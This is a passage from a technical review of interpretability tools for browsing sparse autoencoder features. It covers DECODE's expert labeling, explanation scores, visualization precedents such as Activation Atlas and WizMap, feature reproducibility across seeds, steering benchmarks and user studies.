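Differences between an explanation's fuzz and detection scores can show that it describes a feature's tokens well but not their contexts. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B whose explanation was about verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. The explanation scored 0.90 on fuzz, because the scoring model could recognize a marked "is" as such a verb. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because many sentences that don't activate the feature also contain such a verb.

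Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations and measured how well three scores matched those ratings. The rank correlation was 0.69 for the fuzz score, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding. DECODE nevertheless weights the three scores equally in the average it uses to set aside low-scoring features.

None of the scores would have revealed the "sta" problem. They test explanations against a random sample of texts that don't activate the feature, and few of those texts contain the word "state". "Words beginning with *sta*" would score well as an explanation of feature 13143, even though the feature doesn't activate on "state". Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest testing explanations on texts that activate similar features.

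Better explanations can also score lower. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne asked interpretability researchers to explain 27 features of Gemma 2 2B, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model. The researchers' explanations averaged 58 percent on detection, compared with 85 percent for automated ones. For one feature, the automated explanation "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 percent. A researcher's longer explanation, which noted that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 percent. Careful explanations tend to include qualifications, which seem to make the scoring model less accurate.

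### From a hundred labels to 16,384

A person would need about 270 hours to judge all 16,384 features in the SAE at one minute each. DECODE's users label a small number of them by hand, and a classifier extends their judgments to the rest.

The classifier is a support vector machine, which fits the boundary that leaves the widest gap between categories, and it retrains as the user adds labels. It uses numbers rather than the texts or explanations themselves. In the second and third stages, its input is 11 numbers per feature, which summarize the three scores, the agreement between explanations, and the activations. For pairs of features, it uses eight numbers, including the similarity of the two directions.

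DECODE recommends what to label in three phases. The user first labels typical cases, one from each of 20 clusters, or 30 in the last stage. The user then labels the cases closest to the classifier's current boundary, where it is least certain. A chart shows how many predictions change after each retraining. Once few predictions change, DECODE adds two other kinds of classifier and shows the user cases where the first one is confident but the others disagree. The user can then apply the predictions to all features above a chosen confidence level, and finally to the rest.

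This assumes that features with similar numbers have the same problem. That is plausible for separating well-explained features from noisy ones, which should usually have lower scores and less agreement. It is much less plausible for separating explanations that miss syntax from those that miss context. An explanation that omits a word ending can score as badly as one that omits a topic, and the 11 numbers may look alike for both.

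### How accurate were the labels?

Three interpretability researchers each went through all three stages in a single session, giving 138 to 168 labels in 112 to 132 minutes. Some of those labels were intermediate judgments, and each researcher put only 85 to 106 features into a final category by hand. The classifier therefore assigned over 99 percent of the final labels.

To check the labels, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had placed in a final category. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the researchers labeled these features without seeing the experts' answers. The researcher then consulted Claude's reasons and chose the final labels. Kim and colleagues do not treat these labels as ground truth, and the method again relies partly on a language model's judgment.

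They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. A person who identified the well-explained and noisy features perfectly but got nothing right in the other three categories would score $(1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.4$.

| Labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Scores and thresholds alone, no expert | 0.36 |
| One expert, manual and propagated labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
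| One expert, manual labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, propagated labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Two experts together | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| All three experts together | 0.62 |

An expert's two hours of work seem to have gained almost nothing over the automatic scores, but the two methods made different mistakes. The scores alone identified only 10 percent of the noisy features and misclassified 58 percent as well explained. The experts' labels identified 67 to 87 percent of the noisy features, but only 55 to 75 percent of the well-explained ones, compared with 84 percent for the scores. Accepting a noisy feature is probably the worse mistake for someone who needs trustworthy features to build on.

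The classifier's propagated labels played no part in the group's score of 0.62, so the apparently large improvement is not evidence of their quality. When Kim and colleagues combined the experts' labels, they used a manual label wherever any of the three had supplied one, and features entered the reference set only if they had at least one. The group's score is about the same as each expert's score for manual labels alone, and we can't use it to judge the labels on the other 16,151 features.

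Most of the improvement came from having more features labeled by hand, although Kim and colleagues recommend combining several experts' judgments. Replacing propagated labels with another expert's manual ones changed 259 labels across the three sessions, for a net gain of 158 correct labels. Majority voting changed 21 labels, for a net gain of nine. It could not have helped much more, since only 33 features had manual labels from more than one expert.

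The features in the reference set are harder to classify than those in the SAE as a whole, because DECODE steers users toward ambiguous features and these make up much of the set. The propagated labels may be considerably better on ordinary features, but nobody has measured this.

### Are noisy features the main failure?

After propagation, all three experts' results had noisy activation as by far the most common failure:

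| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

Noisy features made up 43 to 46 percent of the total. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE and that better explanation prompts would not fix them.

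Some of these counts are based on very few hand labels. For missed syntax, the first expert labeled three features and the second labeled six, from which their classifiers predicted totals of 70 and 1,187. The counts for noisy features are much more consistent, but this is weaker support than it seems because all three experts had the same tutorial and their classifiers used the same 11 numbers. The experts also disagreed mainly about how strict to be when choosing between "well explained" and "noisy", the distinction that matters most here.

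Errors at that boundary could move the total a long way. Suppose the final labels catch 80 percent of the noisy features but also call 30 percent of the others noisy. If 30 percent of all features are really noisy, the reported share will be

$$0.8 \cdot 0.3 + 0.3 \cdot 0.7 = 0.45$$

If only 10 percent of the other features are labeled noisy, a reported 45 percent means that half of all features are noisy. The experts' results are compatible with either case.

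The ranking of the failure types is more reliable than their percentages. Of the 81 labels that experts manually assigned to features with inadequate explanations, 61 were for noisy activation. The sample wasn't random, but the classifier influenced these labels only by recommending some of the features. Incoherent splitting is harder to rank because the 0.40 threshold may have missed many cases.

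It is less clear whether these features are flaws in the SAE. "Noisy" means that a person found no pattern in 20 short texts. A feature could look noisy because it has several unrelated meanings or because it promotes certain words in the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 percent of the features they studied are better explained by their effect on the output. For example, one seems to predict words related to applications. Kim and colleagues accept that such features may need their own category.

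Explanations also account for more of the problems in Parkhamchuk and Payne's results. They found fault with 19 of 50 automated explanations. Seven covered too much or too little, seven overlooked a feature's role in the output, two were wrong and three were hard to read. Their scheme had no category for features without a pattern, so they could not have found that noise was the main problem. Even so, they suspect that the quality of the SAE limits how good explanations can get.

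Another SAE might give a different answer. Neuronpedia's *GEMMA-2-9B · 31-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K*, the page for an SAE that matches Kim and colleagues' description, reports an average of 118 active features per token, which means the average feature is active on one token in 139. Paulo and colleagues used an SAE of the same size for the same layer, but with an average of 35 active features per token, so its average feature is active on only one token in 468. A feature that is active more often has more room for unrelated uses. In their tests on first letters, Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with more active features per token tended to have features that were active on too many words. The noisy share could therefore be lower in the sparser SAE, although its features might have more gaps of the "state" kind.

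The first expert suggested that DECODE show users a random sample of the automatically labeled features. This would be the most useful addition, because an expert who labeled 100 random features by hand could estimate the share of noisy features to within about 10 percentage points without relying on the classifier. At the pace of these sessions, the labeling would take a little over two hours.

### Reading the explanation first

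Manual labels also have weaknesses, and one depends on the order in which people look at the evidence. The first and third experts read the texts and formed a guess before comparing it with the explanations, while the second expert read the explanations first.

The explanations for feature 10361 shared the idea of "missing". The second expert looked for that idea in the texts, found few matches and decided that the explanations were inadequate. In the next stage, the expert read more closely, found phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the same idea in other words, and changed the label to "well explained". The same expert made this kind of reversal for two more features, and the other two experts made none.

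Kim and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first information one receives. The expert rejected good explanations after searching for them too literally. Accepting a bad explanation would be harder to notice, because a feature labeled "well explained" in the second stage never reaches the third, where the expert caught these errors. With only one expert and three features, the cause could also be the expert's personal style rather than the reading order.

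The recommended remedy is to make users examine the texts before they see any explanation. DECODE's second stage encourages this by placing the texts above the explanations, but users can still see the explanations before making a guess. The first stage instead puts the best-scoring explanation above each feature's texts.

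## What visualization research offers for browsing millions of features

A person who spent one minute on each feature, roughly the pace of DECODE's experts, would need 283 working years of 2,000 hours to go through the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary. Covering only the 12 million live features would take 100 working years.

Screen space is also limited. A plot of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has one pixel for each of a million features, but with 34 million features, each pixel would have to represent 34. If a readable label takes 100 by 15 pixels, about 660 labels would fill the whole plot.

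Someone with half an hour can read about 34 feature pages, so a tool has to narrow 34 million features down to about 34. Visualization researchers have worked on similar problems since long before sparse autoencoders, using databases, court records and image classifiers.

### Overview first

The best-known rule in visualization research comes from Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". Shneiderman printed the line ten times, once for each project in which he had rediscovered it, so the rule summarizes his experience as a designer rather than experimental results.

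In theory, zooming alone can achieve most of the reduction. Shneiderman gave a usual zoom factor of 3 to 30 between an overview and a detail view, with intermediate views for larger factors. If the factor applies to both width and height, a zoom of 30 shows 1/900 of the overview. Two such zooms in succession show 1/810,000, or about 42 of the 34 million features if they are evenly spread.

It is hard to know where to zoom. The user has to pick one of 900 regions, twice, with only the labels as a guide. For features, those labels usually come from written explanations, and by DECODE's estimate about half of the explanations for one SAE's features were inadequate. The projection also distorts distances, so a feature may not be in the same region as its neighbors. If the user picks the wrong region at the first zoom, they will not find the feature at the second.

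Six independent filters that each keep one feature in ten would reduce 34 million features to 34, but useful filters are hard to find. In SAE Semantic Explorer, which has 1.7 million features, choosing one layer leaves about 65,000. Keeping the tenth with the best explanation scores leaves 6,500, and keeping the rarest tenth of those leaves 650. This is still far more than the few dozen items whose details Shneiderman expected people to browse easily, and none of these filters relates to the user's question.

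Shneiderman thought some searches were better started from a list than from a picture. He noted that a foreigner who has heard of New Orleans but doesn't know where it is may do better with an alphabetical list than with a map of 1,000 American cities. A list may also be better for someone looking for a superhero feature, who knows the word but not where the feature would appear on a map.

### Search first

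Van Ham and Perer (2009), in *Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand*, proposed starting with a list of search results. They argued that many people who work with large networks want to understand one item and its connections. For example, a fraud analyst starts from a suspicious bank account, and a programmer starts from the code they want to change. In their system, the user searches, picks a result and sees a small network around it. Clicking on an item brings in more of its neighbors.

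To decide what belongs in that small network, the system uses a measure called degree of interest, which Furnas (1986), in *Generalized Fisheye Views*, introduced. Furnas had noticed that people often picture their own neighborhood in great detail and only the major landmarks further away. As Jakobsen and Hornbæk explain, an item's degree of interest rises with its general importance and falls with its distance from whatever the user is looking at. Van Ham and Perer added a term for the search:

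$$\text{DOI}(x \mid y, z) = A(x) + U(x, z) + D(x, y)$$

Here $A(x)$ is the general importance of item $x$, $U(x, z)$ is how well it matches the search $z$, and $D(x, y)$ decreases as $x$ gets farther from the chosen item $y$. The software starts with $y$ and repeatedly adds the most interesting neighbor of anything already on the screen, until it has a set number of items.

This procedure can miss an important item that lies behind a dull one, so each item also receives a share of its neighbors' importance. Leaving out the weights of the links, the importance becomes

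$$A'(x) = \max\left(A(x),\ \delta \max_{n} A'(n)\right)$$

where $n$ runs over the neighbors of $x$ and $\delta$ is less than 1.

Suppose a user starts from a feature for basketball players, and the screen has room for two more features. The starting feature has two neighbors, sports statistics with an importance of 3 and team names with an importance of 1. A California feature with an importance of 10 is linked only to team names. Each link away from the start lowers a feature's score by 1, and none of the three matches the search. Without sharing, sports statistics scores $3 - 1 = 2$ and team names scores $1 - 1 = 0$, so these two fill the screen and leave out California. With $\delta = 0.5$, the importance of team names rises to 5 and its score to 4, so it takes the first place. California then takes the second place with a score of $10 - 2 = 8$.

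Van Ham and Perer tried the system on over 300,000 US federal court cases with 3.3 million citations between them, running it on a laptop. In one scenario, an analyst searched for "religion" and "discrimination" and started from a 1980 case. The displayed network included *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, an important early ruling on job discrimination that neither matched the search nor had a direct link to the starting case. The complete network within two links of the starting case would have had 2,345 cases. In another scenario, an analyst searched for "evolution" and chose a case about the evolution of common law. The cases about biology were seven links away from it.

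Both results would be useful for browsing features. If a search missed a feature because its explanation was wrong, the feature could still appear as a neighbor of one that the search found. And if a search for "plant" led to a feature surrounded by others for machinery, the user would suspect that it was about factories. But van Ham and Perer wrote the scenarios behind these results themselves, without legal training, and describe the evidence as anecdotal.

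Court cases also cite each other, while features have no such ready-made links, so a designer has to decide what connects two features. Reasonable choices include similar directions, activity on the same texts and effects on each other in one prompt, and these can produce very different neighborhoods.

General importance is also hard to define. The most cited court cases were often procedural rulings of little interest, so van Ham and Perer stopped counting citations beyond 1,600. Total activation would be a similarly poor measure of a feature's importance, since the features that ranked highest on it in Zhang and Wang's tests tended to be harder to interpret.

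*Facets*, by Pienta, Kahng and colleagues, ranks neighbors by how surprising their surroundings are compared with the rest of the network and by how well they match what the user has explored so far. A surprise score might lower the rank of features that are connected to everything. Facets returned results in under 1.5 seconds on networks with up to 5 million links. People in a user study found it easy to learn and exciting to use, but that doesn't show whether it led them to better results.

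### One prompt removes most of the features

Attribution graphs resemble this idea, although Ameisen and colleagues did not present them that way. The item of interest is the predicted token, and each feature's degree of interest is its estimated influence on that token.

Choosing a single token narrows the set of features to browse far more than ranking does. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 of 34 million features were active on an average token, so choosing one token cuts the number by a factor of more than 100,000 without a map, labels or explanations. Ranking the active features by their effect on the output and keeping the top 30 cuts the number by up to another factor of 10.

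This is by far the best method, but it finds only features that are active on a text the user has thought of, so it cannot show what else is in the dictionary.

### Activation Atlas, Summit and NeuroCartography

Researchers had more success building overviews of entire networks for image models. Between 2019 and 2021, three groups built overviews of InceptionV1, a model that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

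Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, ran a million photographs through the model and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each. They used UMAP to place the vectors on a plane, laid a grid over it, and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each average, they adjusted an image until the model produced similar activations. The result is a page of small synthetic pictures, with animal heads in one area, fur and legs below them, and beaches further down. A label on each cell names the category that its average vector most supports.

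Carter and colleagues used an atlas of this kind to predict a mistake that an image classifier would make. One cell that supported "great white shark" looked like the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a gray whale, the model classified the whale as a great white shark. They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and the model switched to the intended category for about two in five.

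Carter and colleagues warn that the grid can also conceal important features if its cell size is badly chosen. An average of two unrelated activations may look like neither of them. The atlases of two layers do not line up, so similar pictures appear in unrelated places.

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) keeps individual units, called channels, but uses counts to reduce their number. For each photograph of a category, it records the most active channels in every layer, and the five channels in the previous layer that contributed most to each channel. Adding up these records over all photographs of, say, white wolves gives a network with a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand links. The tool then scores the channels with a version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, and keeps only the highest-scoring ones in each layer.

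Hohman and colleagues called their result an attribution graph six years before Anthropic used the term. Their graph summarizes a whole category, while Anthropic's covers one prompt. Hohman and colleagues also added a slider, inspired by work on degree of interest, that removes less important channels from their graph.

The graph for the tench, a fish, contained detectors for fingers, hands and people, and the first fish detectors appeared only in a middle layer. Most of the training photographs of tench showed a person holding the fish. The graph for the lionfish, which has venomous spines, contained no detectors for people. Hohman and colleagues did not test whether the model would still recognize a tench with the hands removed from the photograph, so this finding is less well tested than the baseball one.

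They also found five channels that were highly active whatever the photograph showed, including one that responded to the edge of the image. These channels appeared in many graphs, so the researchers removed them and recomputed every graph. Procedural rulings caused the same problem in the court network, and so did GPT-2's always-active neurons in VISIT. A feature browser should probably exclude such features before it ranks the rest.

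### Grouping without comparing every pair

*NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) groups neurons that detect the same thing, such as the faces of different breeds of dog. Its method avoids comparing every pair of neurons, which matters for large dictionaries. A dictionary of 34 million features has about 580 trillion pairs, and a computer comparing a million pairs per second would need 18 years to get through them.

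The software first finds each neuron's 200 most activating photographs. Two neurons are similar if their lists overlap, and the measure of overlap is

$$s = \frac{\text{photographs on both lists}}{\text{photographs on either list}}$$

To avoid computing $s$ for every pair, it puts all the photographs in a random order and notes which photograph on each neuron's list comes first. The chance that two neurons have the same first photograph is exactly $s$. The software does this with 6,000 random orders, in 2,000 sets of three. If two neurons agree on all three photographs in any set, they land in the same group. The probability of that is

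$$1 - (1 - s^3)^{2000}$$

Two neurons with 36 photographs in common have $s = 36/364 \approx 0.1$ and land together with a probability of about 86 percent. With only four in common, the probability is 0.2 percent. The work grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but storing 6,000 results for each of 34 million features would take about 800 gigabytes at four bytes per result.

Neurons for cars and neurons for roads often respond to the same photographs, so a second step keeps neurons together only if they are active in the same parts of the image. In a large-scale evaluation, people found that the groups represented coherent concepts. Park and colleagues also made a map that places neurons near each other if they often respond to the same photographs, even if they respond to different parts of the image, such as neurons for a dog's face and a dog's tail.

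The first step would work with texts in place of photographs, and the second with tokens in place of image regions. Together they would group near-duplicate features, but they would fail to group many features that result from splitting. For example, the second step would separate the features for "sta" and "state" in DECODE because they are never active on the same word. A tool would also have to compare the features' directions.

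### What text lacks

All three tools depend on pictures that people can recognize at a glance. In an atlas of 40 by 40 cells, a person can look over the 1,600 small pictures and soon notice that the animals are in one corner. If each cell held a ten-word explanation instead, the page would have 16,000 words and take over an hour to read at 240 words per minute.

Text has no good equivalent of the synthetic pictures either, because a word cannot be changed slightly. With an image, software can change a pixel slightly and check whether the activations move in the right direction. Tools for language models therefore have to use example texts, lists of promoted tokens and written explanations, all of which take longer to read than a picture.

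The position of an activation is also less informative in text than in images. A bright patch over a dog's nose usually shows what the neuron detected, but a highlighted token may be the last word of a paragraph whose overall tone activated the feature.

Carter and colleagues hoped that others would develop similar atlases for text. AttentionViz is partly a response, since Yeh and colleagues name Activation Atlas as an inspiration. But AttentionViz's maps consist of colored dots, and users have to point at the dots or search for a word to learn what they represent.

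### WizMap and Embedding Atlas

Displaying millions of points is no longer much of a problem. Two general-purpose tools can do it in a web browser for any collection of vectors, once a method such as UMAP has placed them on a plane. Hohman, who led the work on Summit, contributed to both.

*WizMap* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) focuses on labels. It divides the plane into four squares, each of these into four smaller ones, and so on. It labels a square with words that are common in that square's texts and rare in other squares, much as ConceptViz labels its groups. As the user zooms in, labels for smaller squares replace those for larger ones. WizMap counts the words only once, in the smallest squares, and adds up these counts for the larger ones. Summarizing 1.8 million texts at three levels took about 55 seconds on a laptop. At that rate, 34 million explanations would take about 17 minutes.

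However, more levels would be necessary. Ten divisions produce about a million squares, each with about 32 features if the 34 million are evenly spread. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels are sensitive to the size of the squares. A square's border can split a group of related features, or one square can contain two groups and get a label that mixes them.

WizMap draws contour lines under the points to show where they are densest. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier user study in which people found contour lines alone too limiting for examining a small area. WizMap can also overlay two collections, as Wang and colleagues did with 1.8 million prompts for an image generator and the 1.8 million images it produced. The same display could show where a dictionary of 4 million features has groups, such as the earthquake features in Claude 3 Sonnet, that a dictionary of 1 million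 lacks.

*Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that, on a laptop with an Apple M1 Pro chip, redrew up to 4 million points 60 times per second and more than 10 million points 25 times per second. The 12 million live features in Anthropic's largest dictionary are around the limit of this test. The test used synthetic points in a view of 1,600 by 1,600 pixels, so even 4 million points outnumbered the pixels. In such cases, the tool can show density with shading and contours instead of separate dots.

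For browsing features, its charts may be more useful than its speed. In a demonstration with 196,630 wine reviews, charts beside the map show each wine's country, price and score. Selecting the United States, France and Italy highlights 140,732 reviews on the map and updates every other chart. With features, the charts could show each feature's layer, how often it is active, and its detection and fuzz scores. A user could then check whether a neat group on the map consists mostly of features with bad explanations. A user might have noticed the "Markers" group in Concept Explorer this way, since it existed because of a misunderstood prompt.

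Neither tool has had a user study. Two of Embedding Atlas's developers compared its functions with those of five other tools, but that comparison doesn't show whether people understand a collection better after using it.

### How the language-model tools compare

The tools for language models differ most in where the user begins:

| Tool | Unit shown | Items demonstrated | Entry point | Method of reduction |
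|---|---|---|---|---|
| exBERT | Hidden state | Every token of a novel | A word in the user's sentence | The 50 most similar tokens |
| Dodrio | Attention head | 144 | Grid of all heads | Scores for grammar and meaning |
| AttentionViz | Query or key | About 10,000 for each of 144 heads | Grid of all heads | t-SNE, UMAP or PCA |
| InTraVisTo | Hidden state | One text in 32 layers | The user's prompt | One decoded word per state |
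| DeepDecipher | Neuron | 18,432 with graphs | A word or neuron number | Index of activating tokens |
| Transluce's interface | Neuron | 458,752 | Something the model did | Groups made by an AI assistant |
| Neuronpedia | Mainly SAE features | Over 50 million | A description or a text | Similarity or activation |
| Anthropic's feature browser | SAE feature | Up to 34 million | A chosen feature | Neighbors by direction |
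| Anthropic's attribution graphs | Transcoder feature | 30 million | One prompt | Influence on the output, then grouping by hand |
| ConceptViz | SAE feature | About 426,000 | A concept | Ranking of layers, then groups |
| SAE Semantic Explorer | SAE feature | 1.7 million | A list of concepts | Removal of features that match nothing |
| Concept Explorer | SAE feature | 36,864 | Map of landmarks | Levels of detail |
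| SAEfarer | SAE feature | 6,144 | A type of mistake | Share of texts with that mistake |
| DECODE | SAE feature | 16,384 | Cases chosen by software | Labels extended by a classifier |

Every tool in the table with more than 100,000 neurons or features starts from a prompt, a concept or a chosen feature. Concept Explorer is the only one that opens with a map of features, and it has the third-smallest collection of features. Dodrio and AttentionViz also open with an overview, but 144 heads fit on one screen. (ConceptViz stayed fast with up to a million features per layer in speed tests, but its examples use 16,384.)

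Designers have mostly chosen the order that van Ham and Perer recommended. Their choice doesn't show that this order works better, because no one has given two groups of people the same features and had one group start with a map and the other with a search box. The numbers in the table count everything the software held, but users looked at only a tiny part of it.

### Which lessons have evidence from features

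The Kobe Bryant prompt and Arora and colleagues' test of verb agreement make ranking by effect on the output the best-supported option. A tool that starts from a prompt should therefore sort its list by effect rather than by activation, which is a poor substitute.

Researchers have also tested grouping, at least on single prompts, by changing groups of neurons or features together and observing the effect on the model's answer. Park and colleagues grouped a whole dictionary in advance, but they did so with an image model, so for now their work is only an analogy for language models. Grouping a language model's dictionary this way would help most with searches that return many near-copies, such as the eleven San Francisco features.

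The evidence for concept search is weaker, because the ConceptViz study mainly recorded the students' opinions. It still seems sensible to offer search by activation alongside search by explanation, as Neuronpedia does, because the two fail in different ways. Measuring how many relevant features each search misses would be more informative than another usability questionnaire, and it would be straightforward with a set of features whose effects researchers have already confirmed.

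Maps with several levels of detail exist for features, but only their developers have reported findings from them. Linked charts like those in Embedding Atlas, surprise scores like those in Facets, and networks that grow outward from a search result were all developed for other kinds of data. The growing network looks the most promising of these three, because the time needed to choose which items to show depends on how many appear on the screen and hardly at all on the size of the collection. It can also show a neighboring feature even if that feature's explanation is wrong. Before applying it to features, researchers would have to find out which kind of link between features leads people to useful neighbors.

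Shneiderman recommended keeping a history of the user's actions so that people could retrace and refine their steps, and he noted in 1996 that most prototypes lacked one. A history would also help readers judge claims about features. Someone who opens 40 feature pages and reports the one with a striking pattern has had 40 chances to find a coincidence, and a reader who sees only that page can't know this. A tool could record every feature the user opened and every steering strength they tried, and attach the list to whatever they publish.

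## Is browsing features worth the effort?

A record of every page a user opened would help readers discount findings that came from luck, but it would not help if the features were accidents of training. It is also unclear whether feature browsers lead people to true conclusions, because few researchers have tested this. Language models have also begun to examine features, which may leave people with less reason to browse them.

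### The same data, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features for Pythia 160M shared 42 percent of their features, and two with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent.

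Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in one SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.87 on detection, but the feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A user could therefore read a clear and accurate page about a feature that another training run would not have produced.

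Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features that don't reappear in other SAEs tend to be less important. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and compared only decoder directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. About half the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95 percent of the others), and about a tenth were unstable (reappearing in at most 5 percent). The smaller dictionaries may explain part of the difference from the earlier results, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as dictionaries grew. That trend suggests that features in a dictionary of 34 million would be less reproducible.

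Gerasimov and colleagues then removed random stable features from the reconstruction and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are less active. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. Unstable features were more often about surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the explanations for unstable features, compared with 11 percent for stable ones.

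Even the unstable features are not pure noise. Suppose one SAE has three features with the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another has

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$$

No cosine similarity between the two sets is above 0.67, so none of the features counts as reappearing under the 0.7 rule. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the unstable features of different SAEs lay in largely the same part of the space. They caution that this may not explain every unstable feature.

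A feature browser could show the share of SAEs trained with other random seeds in which each feature reappears, and let users hide the unstable ones. Explanation scores can't replace this measure. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but explanations could still score highly on detection.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues argue that findings about AI models also need tests against explicit alternatives. For Gemma Scope, the source of SAE Semantic Explorer's features, the obvious test is to compare SAEs trained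 from different seeds. That would require training new SAEs, because every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, according to what Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose.

### Steering without features

If features are good units for understanding a model, we might expect them to be good for controlling it too. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this with concepts taken from the explanations of Gemma Scope features, 500 for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. The SAE method used the feature whose explanation matched the concept. Most of the competing methods learned from up to 144 short texts per concept, written by language models, with half of them containing the concept.

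A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the user's instruction ($i$) and was fluent ($f$). The overall score is

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. A model that writes fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question would therefore score 0.

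Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means, a much simpler method that subtracts the average hidden state of texts without the concept from that of texts with it. SAEs also did worse at detecting concepts in new text, where difference-in-means was among the best methods.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that the explanations were part of the problem. They replaced them with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. For example, they labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. They removed features with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches on each site, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. The features then steered Gemma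 2 9B about as well on several sites as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, but prompting still worked better.

Choosing the 50 best matches must account for some of the improvement, since AxBench did not select features this way. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their old Neuronpedia explanations. The method also needs thousands of labeled posts, which could be used for difference-in-means instead. Still, the result shows that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen features can do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer, which could help with choosing features.

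### Back to neurons

A more radical criticism is that researchers don't need learned features at all. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons in early image models were confusing for ordinary reasons, such as design flaws in the networks and weak tools for studying them. In better-designed versions, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

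In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on prompts about two unrelated topics, a password cracker called John the Ripper and the authorship of the last of the four Gospels, but it adds "John" in both cases. Transluce's automated description of the neuron does not mention John, so a search for the name would miss it.

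If neurons turn out to be good enough, most of the browsing tools would still be useful for browsing neurons instead of features. Anyone studying a published model would also avoid the seed problem, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same neurons.

### A poor control can be a good clue

The best defense of browsing features is that it gives researchers hypotheses to test in other ways. On the Dallas prompt, for example, researchers saw signs of an intermediate Texas step in the features and confirmed it by swapping in California features. It doesn't matter much whether another seed would have produced the same Texas feature, as long as the test measures what the model does.

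A test that doesn't use the feature is even better. Suppose a feature page suggests that a model represents whether someone is testing it. A researcher could write new prompts with and without signs of a test, compute a difference-in-means direction from them, and see whether changing the hidden state along that direction alters the model's answers. Jørgensen and Hansen similarly see feature steering as more useful for research than for products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model but value it as a way to confirm what a feature means.

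As a source of hypotheses, these tools are worth using only if they produce more true ones per hour than simpler methods, such as chatting with the model or reading its outputs. No study of these tools has measured whether they do.

### What the user studies measured

Only some of the tools have had any kind of user study:

| Tool | Participants | Task | Measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
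| AttentionViz | 4 experts | Watch a demonstration and comment | Opinions | None |
| NeuronautLLM | 2 expert reviewers, 5 specialists | Review or try the tool | Interviews and usability tests | None reported |
| PatchLens | 61 people | Learn how language models generate text | 13-question test | Transformer Explainer |
| ELIA | 18 undergraduates | Interpret three pages of displays | Multiple-choice answers, interviews | None |
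| ConceptViz | 12 students | Find a feature for negative emotions, then explore | Ratings and interviews | None |
| SAEfarer | 5 PhD students | Explore a news classifier | Usability questionnaire | None |
| DECODE | 3 interpretability researchers | Sort features into five categories | Agreement with reference labels | Automatic scores alone |

exBERT, InTraVisTo, SAE Semantic Explorer and Concept Explorer have only their developers' own examples.

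PatchLens is the only one that researchers compared with another interactive tool, and its users did no better.

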